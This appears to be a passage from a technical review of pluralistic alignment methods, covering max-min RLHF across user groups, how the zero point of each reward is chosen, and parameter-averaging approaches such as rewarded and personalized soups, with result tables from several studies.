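The theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds after both corrections, and the bound depends more steeply on group size. For groups with shares of 80% and 20%, the smaller group's bound is sixteen times the larger group's, instead of four times.

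The theorem still gives only a lower bound, and that bound doesn't account for the reference model. With equal numbers of Anas and Bens, the two groups have the same share and the same distinctness, so their bounds are the same. Their actual gaps under the pooled reward are 0.97 for Ana and 0.43 for Ben, because the reference model already favours Ben's answer.

The theorem also supports max-min training less than it first appears to, because a max-min policy leaves gaps too. Each gap is between a shared policy and one made for a single group, and no shared policy can match both Ana's policy and Ben's.

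### The experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of the choices came from a group that wanted positive reviews and 20% from a group that wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did little to keep them short. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

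This was a favourable case because a single review can easily satisfy both preferences. In the data, the majority also cared little about length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so neither group had to give anything up.

The second test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and groups with opposed instructions. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with the untrained base model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's stated preference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won for the first and second group in each pair. The ratios are of first-group users to second-group users in the data for the single reward.

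| Groups | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: for a schoolchild / for a PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2: concise / very informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3: friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

In every pair, single-reward training at 10:1 left the minority worse off than no training. The max-min policy beat the base model for all six groups, and it beat the 10:1 policy by 10 to 15 percentage points for the second group.

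Much of that advantage may come from the data rather than the rule. The researchers fitted the mixture to groups of equal size, while the baseline's data favored the majority 10:1. The fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained at 1:1, where the second group's advantage shrinks to 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these differences could easily be chance, although all three are in the same direction. GPT-4 also supplied the simulated preferences, so no human judged the training data or the results.

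A later test by Wang, Gui and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained a max-min policy from Qwen 2.5-7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the reference model it started from. On helpfulness, its weakest objective, the policy won 44.6% of decided comparisons with β = 0.1 and 46.1% with β = 0.5, so it did worse than the reference model. With β = 0.5, a policy trained on helpfulness alone won 47.6% on its own weakest objective. Max-min training raises the lowest score among the reward models, but in this experiment it didn't raise the lowest score from the judges.

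### Full weight, little data

The rule gives a small group as much influence as the group needs, but it can't make up for missing data about what the group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with different group sizes. The max-min policy served the minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority's share reached about 20%, the share used in the original experiment.

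The proposed remedy is to let the groups share data by modeling each group's reward as a weighted sum of a few traits. Comparisons from all groups help train the traits, but each group has its own weights. If both groups like correct answers, the model can learn what a correct answer looks like from the majority's data, and it needs the minority's few comparisons only to estimate how much the minority cares about correctness.

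Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority mainly wanted positive sentiment, with some brevity. For mathematics, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred short ones and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The researchers told the algorithm who belonged to which group. The figures are the minority's average score, computed from the formula that defined its preferences.

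| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true formulas scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so using estimated rewards left the minority much worse off at every share. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, it did slightly worse than separate rewards when the minority share was 15% or more, perhaps because the shared traits reflected the majority's data too closely. The separate-reward scores for mathematics also vary erratically (0.239 at 1%, then 0.137 at 5%), so small differences in those columns mean little.

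### Who is worst off?

Even perfect data about choices wouldn't be enough to identify the worst-off group. The training loop finds that group by comparing one group's reward with another's, but Bradley-Terry data don't determine the level of either group's reward. If one group prefers a brief answer and another prefers a full one, the data show those preferences but not which group has the lower reward.

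| | Brief answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 3 |

Group 1 has the lower reward whichever answer the policy gives, so only group 1's rewards matter under the max-min rule, and the policy gives the brief answer. If we add 4 to both of group 1's rewards, making them 5 and 4, group 2 has the lower reward either way, and the policy gives the full answer. This change doesn't affect group 1's choices, so we couldn't tell from any number of comparisons which version of the rewards is right.

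The level of a trained reward model's scores depends partly on how the network was initialized and how training went. Because this level can differ between prompts, one group may look worst off on questions about grief and another on questions about tax, for reasons unrelated to either group. Wang, Gui and colleagues warn that if one reward is lower than the others for every answer, it will largely determine the policy.

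The same gap appears in the theory of Mukherjee and colleagues, which states that the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy spreads probability most evenly over answers. This can't be true of raw rewards, because adding a constant to a group's reward can make it the best-off group without changing its best policy. The proof drops a term containing log Z(x), which differs between groups and would have accounted for the constant.

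Linking several choices to each person helps find groups but doesn't settle this. Halpern and colleagues review results in which two comparisons per person are enough to apply an egalitarian rule. But those results assume that everybody's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features, which gives all the rewards a common zero.

### Choosing a zero

Defenders of the rule can reply that a developer only needs some reasonable common zero, but there are several candidates, and they lead to different policies. The table shows three of them applied to Ana and Ben with β = 1, along with the pooled reward for comparison. The last two columns give each person's alignment gap, where smaller is better.

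| Training target | Religious | Blended | Secular | Ana's gap | Ben's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 9% | 40% | 51% | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Max-min, zero at each person's least-liked answer | 19% | 62% | 19% | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| Max-min, zero at the reference model | 3% | 44% | 53% | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Max-min, zero at each person's own best policy | 8% | 56% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Setting the zero at each person's least-liked answer assumes that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad. This doesn't change the result for Ana and Ben, because the lowest reward for both is −2, so the second row is the same policy as at the start of this section. With real language models, the worst possible answer is hard to find and probably gibberish. A related approach rescales each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, which also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The guarantees on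 average welfare that Halpern and colleagues survey assume rewards within this range.

Setting the zero at the reference model's score measures each group's gain from training. This is easy to do, and win rates against a base model already work this way, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained on one measure and tested on another. The method assumes that the reference model is a fair starting point. If it already favours Ben, the rule protects his advantage. Ana's favourite answer falls from 10% to 3%, yet she counts as having gained because the blended answer replaces some of the secular ones.

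The last row uses the adjustment from Wang, Gui and colleagues, who subtract β log Z(x) from each group's reward. This term is the most the group could get from any policy after the penalty, so the max-min rule now minimises the largest alignment gap. This fits the theorem much better than the original objective. Without the adjustment, the max-min policy leaves Ben with a gap of 1.39, larger than either gap under the pooled reward. But the most a group could get also depends on the reference model. Ben's best result is 1.66 and Ana's is 0.49, mostly because secular answers were already common in the reference model, so getting fewer of them counts as a large loss for Ben.

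*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), a study of which questions to ask someone whose tastes are uncertain, found the same divergence outside language models. On randomly generated data, questions chosen to raise worst-case satisfaction did better on that criterion than questions chosen to reduce the worst-case shortfall, which did better on shortfall.

Subtracting a constant also leaves the scale of the rewards uncertain, so a group that chooses more consistently will appear to have larger shortfalls. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Wang, Gui and colleagues did for their max-min baseline, removes this problem but assumes that a typical variation in reward matters equally to every group.

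Fitting the data better does not settle any of these choices. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question. That seems right, and it applies as much to choosing the zero point of the rewards as to choosing max-min over an average. A developer who uses the loop without adjusting the rewards still chooses a zero point unintentionally.

### One policy for everyone

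Whichever measure is used, training produces a single policy, so Ana and Ben get the same distribution of answers. Under the original max-min policy, Ana sees the secular answer as often as the religious one, although a policy trained only on her reward would rarely give the secular answer.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the best shared policy, a fixed mix of answers, achieves half the average welfare of a policy that receives each user's type and gives them their preferred answer.

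A max-min policy cannot use that knowledge. The optimisation sets its weights, 0.72 and 0.28 in the example, and they do not describe any actual user. If Carla says she wants 70% religious comfort and 30% secular comfort, the developer has to train again. One alternative Halpern and colleagues list is to keep several policies and select the one that best matches what a user asks for.

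## Training one policy per objective and averaging the parameters

Selecting from ready-made policies works if users want only a few different things, but preference weights allow many settings. If users can set their weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 settings, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001, and the retraining baseline needs a training run for each. Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one run per objective. It makes a policy for any setting by averaging the parameters of the specialised policies, and the averaged model is called a "soup". Personalized soups applies the same method to preferences that users state.

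### The recipe and its cost

The method has three steps:

1. Train. Use reinforcement learning to make one specialised policy per objective, all from the same starting model.
2. Select. Pick merging coefficients λ, none negative and summing to 1, and compute λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N, where θᵢ stands for all the parameters of specialised policy i. Do this for a range of λ, let each merged model answer some validation prompts, and keep the λ whose answers score highest on the user's reward.
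3. Answer. Run the merged model like any other.

The method averages the policies one parameter at a time. If a parameter is 0.54 in the helpfulness policy and 0.48 in the brevity policy, then with λ = (0.7, 0.3) its value in the merged policy is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.522.

The selection step takes some compute, because every candidate must generate answers for a reward model to score, but it involves no training. A developer who sets λ equal to the user's weights can skip this step. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single policy. Adding an objective later takes one more training run, whereas under the retraining baseline, the developer would have to start again.

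Averaging saves training runs only when a developer wants many settings of the preference weights. A developer who needs one fixed compromise can train it directly in a single run, while averaging N policies takes N runs. Rame and colleagues compared averaging two policies with training a separate policy for each of various numbers of settings, for users whose weights were equally likely to fall anywhere between the two objectives. Separate training needed many more than two runs to serve these users as well as averaging did.

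### Two hypotheses and a lemma

Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. Write R_k(θ) for the average reward on objective k of a policy with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is that, for every objective k and every λ,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N).

Linear mode connectivity here means that a merged policy scores at least the weighted average of the original policies' scores on every objective. Suppose the helpfulness policy scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on brevity, and the brevity policy scores 1 on helpfulness and 3 on brevity. If the condition holds, an equal merge of the two scores at least 2 on both.

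That standard is easy to meet, because a system that chose between the two policies by coin toss for each prompt would average exactly 2 on both objectives without any merging. A soup's scores justify merging only if they are clearly above the straight line, although even a soup on the line might give a user more consistent answers than a coin toss.

The second, more ambitious hypothesis is that the soups cover the whole Pareto front, so that for every point on the front some λ gives a merged policy with the same rewards. The first hypothesis doesn't guarantee this. If the equal merge scores 2.1 on both objectives and a policy trained on the equally weighted reward scores 2.6 on both, the soup satisfies the first hypothesis but not the second.

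The lemma concerns a user whose reward is a weighted sum of the objectives, w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N. If the second hypothesis holds, some λ gives a merged policy that maximises this user's reward. If the weights are positive, the user's best policy must lie on the Pareto front, because a policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the others would have a higher weighted reward. By the second hypothesis, some merged policy has the same rewards as that best policy.

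Under the second hypothesis, the soups are already as good as any policy, so the lemma adds little. The lemma also guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't give the value of λ or show that it should equal w.

### Why averaging a nonlinear network can work

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. For example, a small network might have two hidden units, each of which passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. The first unit has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1, so together they return whatever number goes in. Swapping the two units doesn't change what the network computes, but averaging the original with the swapped version sets every parameter to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

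The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that training the policies from the same pretrained model avoids this problem. Pretraining gives each hidden unit a role, and copies of the model largely keep those roles through later training, so averaging combines parameters that do the same job.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that shared early training can determine whether two networks can be averaged without losing accuracy. They trained pairs of image classifiers from identical parameters, changing only random details such as the order of the data, and measured the error of models on the straight line between the two. When the copies separated at random initialisation, the error on the line rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest network. The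 rise disappeared if the copies first shared some training, which was 3% of the usual amount for one small network and 20% for a larger one.

The other ingredient is that the copies don't move far. If f(x, θ) is the network's output for input x, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x, λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) = λ₁f(x, θ₁) + λ₂f(x, θ₂) + an error of order ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. The squared distance makes small changes very forgiving. Suppose the output is simply θ². For θ = 1 and θ = 1.1, the average output is 1.105 and the output at the average is 1.1025, a difference of 0.0025. For θ = 1 and θ = 3, the difference is 1. The distance is 20 times as large and the error 400 times.

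Averaging the parameters of nearby policies therefore approximates averaging their predictions, which is a sensible goal. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) restates the known result that if each specialised policy is the best one for its reward, the best policy for a weighted reward comes from averaging their log-probabilities with the same weights. In the running example, averaging the log-probabilities of Ana's and Ben's policies equally gives the blended answer 54% of the time, exactly as training on the equally weighted reward does. Rame and colleagues found that averaging predictions worked better than averaging parameters for image captions, but it required running both models.

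Rame and colleagues also calculated how much reward a soup can lose when each reward falls off quadratically as the parameters move away from their best values. Suppose each specialised policy scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The equal merge then scores 0.75 on both, well above the 0.5 on a straight line between the two policies' scores. Whether a better policy exists depends on how differently the two rewards respond to the same parameters. If neither reward is more than twice as sensitive as the other to any parameter, the highest possible average of the two rewards is at most 0.78. If the ratio can reach ten, the limit is 0.92. A soup uses one coefficient for the whole network, so it can't favour the helpfulness policy on the parameters that matter most for helpfulness.

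*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each parameter's path during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. For over 70% of parameters, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation, a much closer fit than in supervised training. This result describes the path of a single run, not the line between the parameters of two runs, but it suggests that such training stays in a region where linear approximations are reasonable.

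*Diffract* (2026) examined merges of models that shared a starting model but had continued pretraining on different kinds of text, such as mathematics and instructions. When the starting model had been trained on only 20 billion tokens (word fragments), the merged models fell below the straight line. At 400 billion they were roughly on it, and at 4 trillion they were above it, more clearly for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 1-billion-parameter one. A well-trained modern model should therefore be a better base for soups than the models of 2023, although merging still did worse than training directly on a mixture of the data.

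### What the 2023 experiments measured

For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. For image captions, they trained a smaller model on BLEU1 and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with human-written captions and emphasise precision and recall respectively.

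They scored each front by the area between it and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The scores depend on the scale of the rewards, so they can't be compared between rows.

| Task | Rewarded soup | Retraining baseline |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The soup's area was 8% larger than the baseline's on news and 1% smaller on Reddit, so two training runs did about as well as a whole series on these three tasks. There is less evidence for the second hypothesis on some other tasks, where the researchers had the resources for only one retraining run, with equal weights.

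Soups occasionally outperform retraining. With two reward models for the attractiveness of generated images, a soup that gave the second policy 10% or 20% of the weight outscored the first policy on the reward the first policy was trained on. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging also reduces the effect of random variation in individual training runs. If so, a soup can match retraining partly for reasons unrelated to how well it trades off objectives.

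The captioning experiment also tested ways to choose λ for users with every possible weighting of BLEU1 and ROUGE. Setting λ equal to the user's weights performed nearly as well as the best available soup, and so did choosing λ on separate validation data. This suggests that a user's weights could be used directly to build a model, but the experiment covered only one pair of similar metrics. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, found that setting λ equal to the user's weights can lose up to 24.7% of the attainable utility.

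These experiments represented each user as a formula, so a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 was satisfied, by definition, when 0.7 × BLEU1 + 0.3 × ROUGE was high. All the scores came from reward models and automatic metrics, and in the comparisons above these were the same ones used to train the policies. For several of the chatbot tasks, the two reward models didn't represent different tastes, because both measured whether an answer was adequate and they differed only in their design and training. The experiments are good evidence that averaging parameters can trade one score against another, but they didn't test whether a person who asked for that trade would like the answers.

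### A test on larger models

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on code-writing models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate policy at each of six levels of strictness. The most lenient reward counted a program as correct if it worked on small inputs, and the strictest required it to handle every input within the time and memory limits. On hard problems, stricter training produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, so the share of problems solved hardly changed.

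Averaging the parameters of a leniently trained policy and a strictly trained one produced the same trade-off as the separate training runs. The researchers scored the programs by running them, so flawed reward models were not a concern. But the rewards were versions of one another, which made this an easier case than trading off helpfulness against harmlessness.

They also tried coefficients outside the usual range, such as 1.5 for one policy and −0.5 for the other, which exaggerates the difference between them. The trade-off continued smoothly beyond both trained policies, and the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat up to those values. With more extreme coefficients, the models more often reached the length limit before producing a usable answer.

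The average score stayed flat even though the set of problems solved changed with the coefficient. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 24.4% of hard problems at every coefficient tested and 28.5% at none, while its success on the other 47.2% depended on the coefficient. A user who adjusts a weight may therefore see particular answers go from right to wrong without any change in the average score.

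### Checking the straight line

A developer can test the first hypothesis with little compute by merging two specialised policies at several values of λ and scoring each merged policy on each objective. They then plot the scores against a straight line between the scores of the two original policies. If the scores fall below the line in the middle, merging has damaged the model.

Whether a merge counts as sagging depends on the definition. Frankle and colleagues compare the worst point on the line with the average of the two ends. Song and Zheng compare it with the worse end, which is much more lenient. If two policies score 3 and 1 on helpfulness and their equal merge scores 1.2, the merge passes Song and Zheng's test, although tossing a coin to choose between the policies would average 2. For preference weights, Rame and colleagues' comparison with the straight line between the two policies'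 scores is more useful.

A slight sag on one objective is not necessarily a failure. In the running example, the ideal policy for equal weights gives Ana an expected reward of −0.12, just below the −0.11 she would get from a coin toss between her policy and Ben's. Ben gets 1.20 instead of 0.76, so the policy is a much better compromise. A large sag, or a sag on every objective, is a clearer sign of trouble. The second hypothesis needs a separate check, and a single retraining run at equal weights is a reasonable minimum.

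### Policies trained from scratch

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, give a clear example of a large sag. They trained two policies to control a simulated running robot from the same initial parameters, without a pretrained model. Each policy learned from a different simulated teacher's preferences. The teachers disagreed only mildly, with one weighting two qualities of the robot's behaviour 60:40 and the other 40:60. The table gives each teacher's average score for the merged policies.

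| Coefficient on the second policy | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

At the midpoint, both teachers' scores are about a third of what they are near the ends. The two policies being averaged had evidently learned different ways to run, and the average of their parameters did neither well. Conflict between the teachers' preferences can't explain the drop, because the policies at 0.2 and 0.8 suit both teachers about equally well.

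Language models nearly always start from a pretrained base, so this failure is easy to avoid by averaging only policies that share the same base. A shared base may not be enough, though. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports smooth paths between some pairs of training methods but a sharp barrier between a policy trained with DPO and one trained with a method called RIFT. The size of that barrier is hard to judge because the paper's measure also penalises the DPO policy for writing longer answers. Training every specialised policy with the same method seems a sensible precaution.

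### Training for too long

Longer training moves the copies further apart. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for news summaries and captions and saw no harm. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, went further and got a different result. They trained specialists in mathematics, programming, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety, starting from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They saved each specialist at eight points, from a quarter to five times the training time that gave the lowest error on validation data, and then merged all five specialists.

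Plain averaging worked best when the specialists stopped training early, mostly between a quarter and three quarters of the time each took to reach its own best performance. The results for the 2-billion-parameter model show that stopping each specialist at its best point was too late. By five times the best time, average accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points. In mathematics, the merged 4-billion-parameter model fell from 64.8% to 20.3%.

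| Model | Mathematics | Average of four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before specialist training | 21.8% | 33.2% |
| Each specialist on its own subject | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Plain average, specialists at their best point | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Plain average, best training time for each subject | 43.6% | 40.5% |

With specialists at their individual best, averaging threw away nearly everything they had learned. (The four subjects exclude safety, which the researchers scored separately.)

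The usual warning sign is the barrier between pairs of specialists, measured as extra loss on the straight line between their parameters. It was weak here, rising with training but staying below 0.35. A developer who looked only at the barrier might not expect such a drop in accuracy, so it is safer to test the merged model on the tasks that matter.

TIES, which discards small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in the direction of the others before averaging, worked much better than plain averaging after longer training. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score with TIES rose from 60.3% after the briefest training to 66.7% at three times the best training time. The difference between the methods was just as large for safety. At three times the best training time, the TIES model refused 68.5% of harmful requests, while the plain average refused 17%.

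These specialists learned from worked examples rather than preferences, which limits what the study implies for rewarded soups. Supervised training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the researchers kept the learning rate constant, which may have encouraged drift. They also merged five models instead of two.

The number of models matters because training for different goals tends to change different parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies trained from the same starting point on different rewards changed in nearly perpendicular directions. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) points out that if only one of N models has changed a parameter, an equal average shrinks that change to 1/N of its size.

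This dilution is a loss when the goal is one model with every specialist's skills, but it is partly what a user asks for by setting preference weights. If a user gives five objectives a weight of 0.2 each, the ideal policy for that weighted reward also responds to each objective less strongly than a specialist does. A lower score on a single objective is therefore weaker evidence of failure in a rewarded soup than in a model merged to combine skills.

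### Conflicting comparisons

Rame and colleagues found that soups did best relative to retraining when the rewards were similar. When the second reward was METEOR, a caption metric that differed from the others, retraining did better. They expect soups to do even worse with fully opposed rewards, because the policies would end up further apart. This is a problem for personalisation, since users need preference weights most when objectives conflict.

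Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, try to reduce the conflict by filtering the training data. For each pair of answers, they compute how much better the chosen answer scores than the rejected one on every objective, after putting the reward models on a common scale. With two objectives and gaps g₁ and g₂, the consistency score is

(g₁ + g₂) / (√2 × √(g₁² + g₂²)).

If the chosen answer is better by 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the score is 1. If it is better by 2 on helpfulness but worse by 1 on harmlessness, the score is 0.32. A threshold of about 0.71 keeps only pairs in which the chosen answer is better on both. The researchers then train one policy per objective on the remaining pairs with DPO and average the parameters as before.

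Their argument rests on a bound for the extra loss from merging two policies with coefficients λ and 1 − λ:

extra loss ≤ ½ × λ(1 − λ) × L × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Policies trained on the filtered data were closer together and had changed in more similar directions, so the bound was tighter. Some of this may have a simpler cause, because training on fewer pairs can also produce smaller changes.

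The main test used LLaMA2-7B and a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The table gives reward-model scores, with a filter threshold of 0.7.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness policy, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness policy, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Plain soup of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness policy, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
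| Harmlessness policy, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Soup of the filtered policies | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The soup of filtered policies beats the plain soup on both objectives. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on answers that are good in both respects, since the table shows that the filtered helpfulness policy beats the plain soup on both objectives before any merging. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother merging, but the plain soup was already well above the straight line between the two policies it averages, so conflicting data had not broken linear mode connectivity.

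The plain soup did worse when honesty was added as a third objective. It scored below the honesty policy alone on all three objectives, so a user would have been better off without merging. The filtered soup scored higher than the plain one on all three. In the two-objective tests, GPT-4 also preferred the filtered soup's answers to those of every rival method, though no people judged the answers.

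Filtering narrows the range of trade-offs available to users with strong preferences. The two policies trained on all the data differ by 3.99 points in helpfulness and 3.67 in harmlessness. The two filtered policies differ by 0.85 and 0.59, about a fifth as much. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that stricter filtering shortens the front. It removes the comparisons in which a gain on one objective means a loss on the other, which are the ones users with different weights would disagree about.

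## Merging for declared preferences and testing it with human raters

Scores from reward models don't show whether people would notice the effects of a merge. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained policies for preferences that a user could declare in plain words, merged the policies, and hired 24 crowdworkers to compare the merged models' answers with those of other methods.

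### Six preferences, eight combinations

The study used three pairs of opposed preferences.

| Dimension | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy for an elementary school student | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

An imaginary user picks one option from each row, which gives eight combinations, such as elementary, concise and friendly.

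To train the reward models, the researchers took 10,000 prompts and had Tulu-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, write answers under an instruction such as "be concise". Each prompt then supplied four comparisons per preference:

1. One answer written to fit the preference against another, with GPT-4 choosing the better fit.
2. A fitting answer against a neutral one.
3. A fitting answer against a negative one.
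4. The neutral answer against the negative one.

GPT-4 judged only the first comparison. The researchers fixed the order of the other three in advance, because reward models trained only on the first kind were less robust during reinforcement learning. The training data contained no human judgements.

### One policy for every combination

Jang and colleagues trained six specialised policies from Tulu-7B, one per preference, and averaged the parameters of the three that a user had picked. Their formula allows any merging coefficients that sum to 1, but the example command in their published code lists three policies and no coefficients. The same command also gives the merged model all three preferences as written instructions, so prompting also steered the model towards them.

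The main competing method was Prompted-MORL (P-MORL). Unlike the retraining baseline, P-MORL trains a single policy on all eight combinations and specifies in the prompt which one applies. During training, the policy receives a question followed by three preferences and generates an answer. A reward model scores the answer once for each preference, and the policy learns from the average of the three scores.

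The other four methods were Tulu-7B with no preferences given, Tulu-7B with the preferences in the prompt, ordinary RLHF, and multitask training, which taught one model to imitate the answers GPT-4 had picked.

### GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagree

The test used 50 open-ended questions. The judge compares each pair of answers on each of the three preferences. A win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the answer with a positive total wins the comparison. The aggregated win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, in per cent.

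| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, no preferences given | 44.04 | 42.36 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Preferences in the prompt only | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Multitask training | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| P-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Merging | 55.23 | 55.29 |

Merging ranked first when GPT-4 was the evaluator, but P-MORL ranked first when crowdworkers were. In decided comparisons between the two methods, merging won 53.04% in the GPT-4 evaluation, and P-MORL won 56.21% in the crowdworker evaluation.

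Neither head-to-head result is strong evidence that one method is better, so it seems fair to call them level. The crowdworkers compared answers to 30 questions for each of the eight combinations, and P-MORL won 86 comparisons, lost 67 and tied 87. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least as uneven as the crowdworkers' would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4's about 29% of the time. The comparisons weren't independent, though, because each question appeared once per combination.

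GPT-4 and the crowdworkers favoured the same method in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were the two that asked for a concise answer at PhD level, where GPT-4 preferred merging by 45 wins to 29 and the crowdworkers preferred P-MORL by 24 to 14. This may be because a crowdworker can't easily tell whether only a PhD student in signal processing would follow an answer about audio features.

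The human averages also need some caution because, for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the crowdworkers' win rate in the main results differs from the one in the paper's appendix. Recomputing the averages from the appendix gives 57.5% for multitask training, 57.2% for P-MORL and 54.2% for merging, which would put multitask training, the simplest of the three, first. The counts for P-MORL against merging are the same in both places. The main table also wrongly credits P-MORL with beating multitask training in the GPT-4 results, where multitask training won by 157 to 147.

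The crowdworkers' judgments do support the more modest conclusion that merged models fitted the stated preferences better than the same base model with the preferences only in its prompt. The figure was 62.5% in the main results and 55.1% in the appendix. Both may slightly overstate merging's advantage, because the researchers chose which saved version of each trained policy to use by its reward on the 50 test questions.

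Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, repeated much of the experiment with the same base model, reward training data, questions and scoring rule, using GPT-4 as the only judge. This time a policy trained on all eight combinations beat merging, winning 54.02% of decided comparisons, and merging barely beat prompting, winning 51.34%. The base model without preferences won only 20.9% of its comparisons with merging, against 40.1% in the original study. That difference is far too large to be chance, so details such as how the models sample answers or how the judge is set up must matter a good deal. Win rates from different papers shouldn't be compared directly, even when the questions and base model are the same.

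### Adding preferences and losing helpfulness

Merging has a clearer advantage when the list of preferences grows. Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. They retrained P-MORL on all 16, but for merging they only had to train two new policies and keep the existing six. GPT-4 preferred merging in 59.06% of decided comparisons. Crowdworkers did not judge this extension.

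With two options per dimension, merging needs six specialised policies to cover the eight combinations of three dimensions, and 20 policies to cover the 1,024 combinations of ten. The paper says the training P-MORL needs grows exponentially, because the number of combinations does. But P-MORL is still trained in a single run, and nobody tested whether it has to see every combination to handle them all. For the original eight combinations, merging needed six runs.

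The researchers also had GPT-4 judge which answers were better in general, without mentioning the declared preferences. Ordinary RLHF did best. Merging, P-MORL and multitask training scored close to the untrained Tulu-7B, and prompting alone did clearly worse. Some loss is to be expected, because most people wouldn't call an unfriendly answer helpful, even if a user asked for one.

None of the six preferences covers factual accuracy, so a false answer can win on all three of a user's criteria. In one sample, a merged model responded to a question about whether a banana is a fruit or a herb with the false claim that the ancient Greeks and Romans used bananas to carry love letters.

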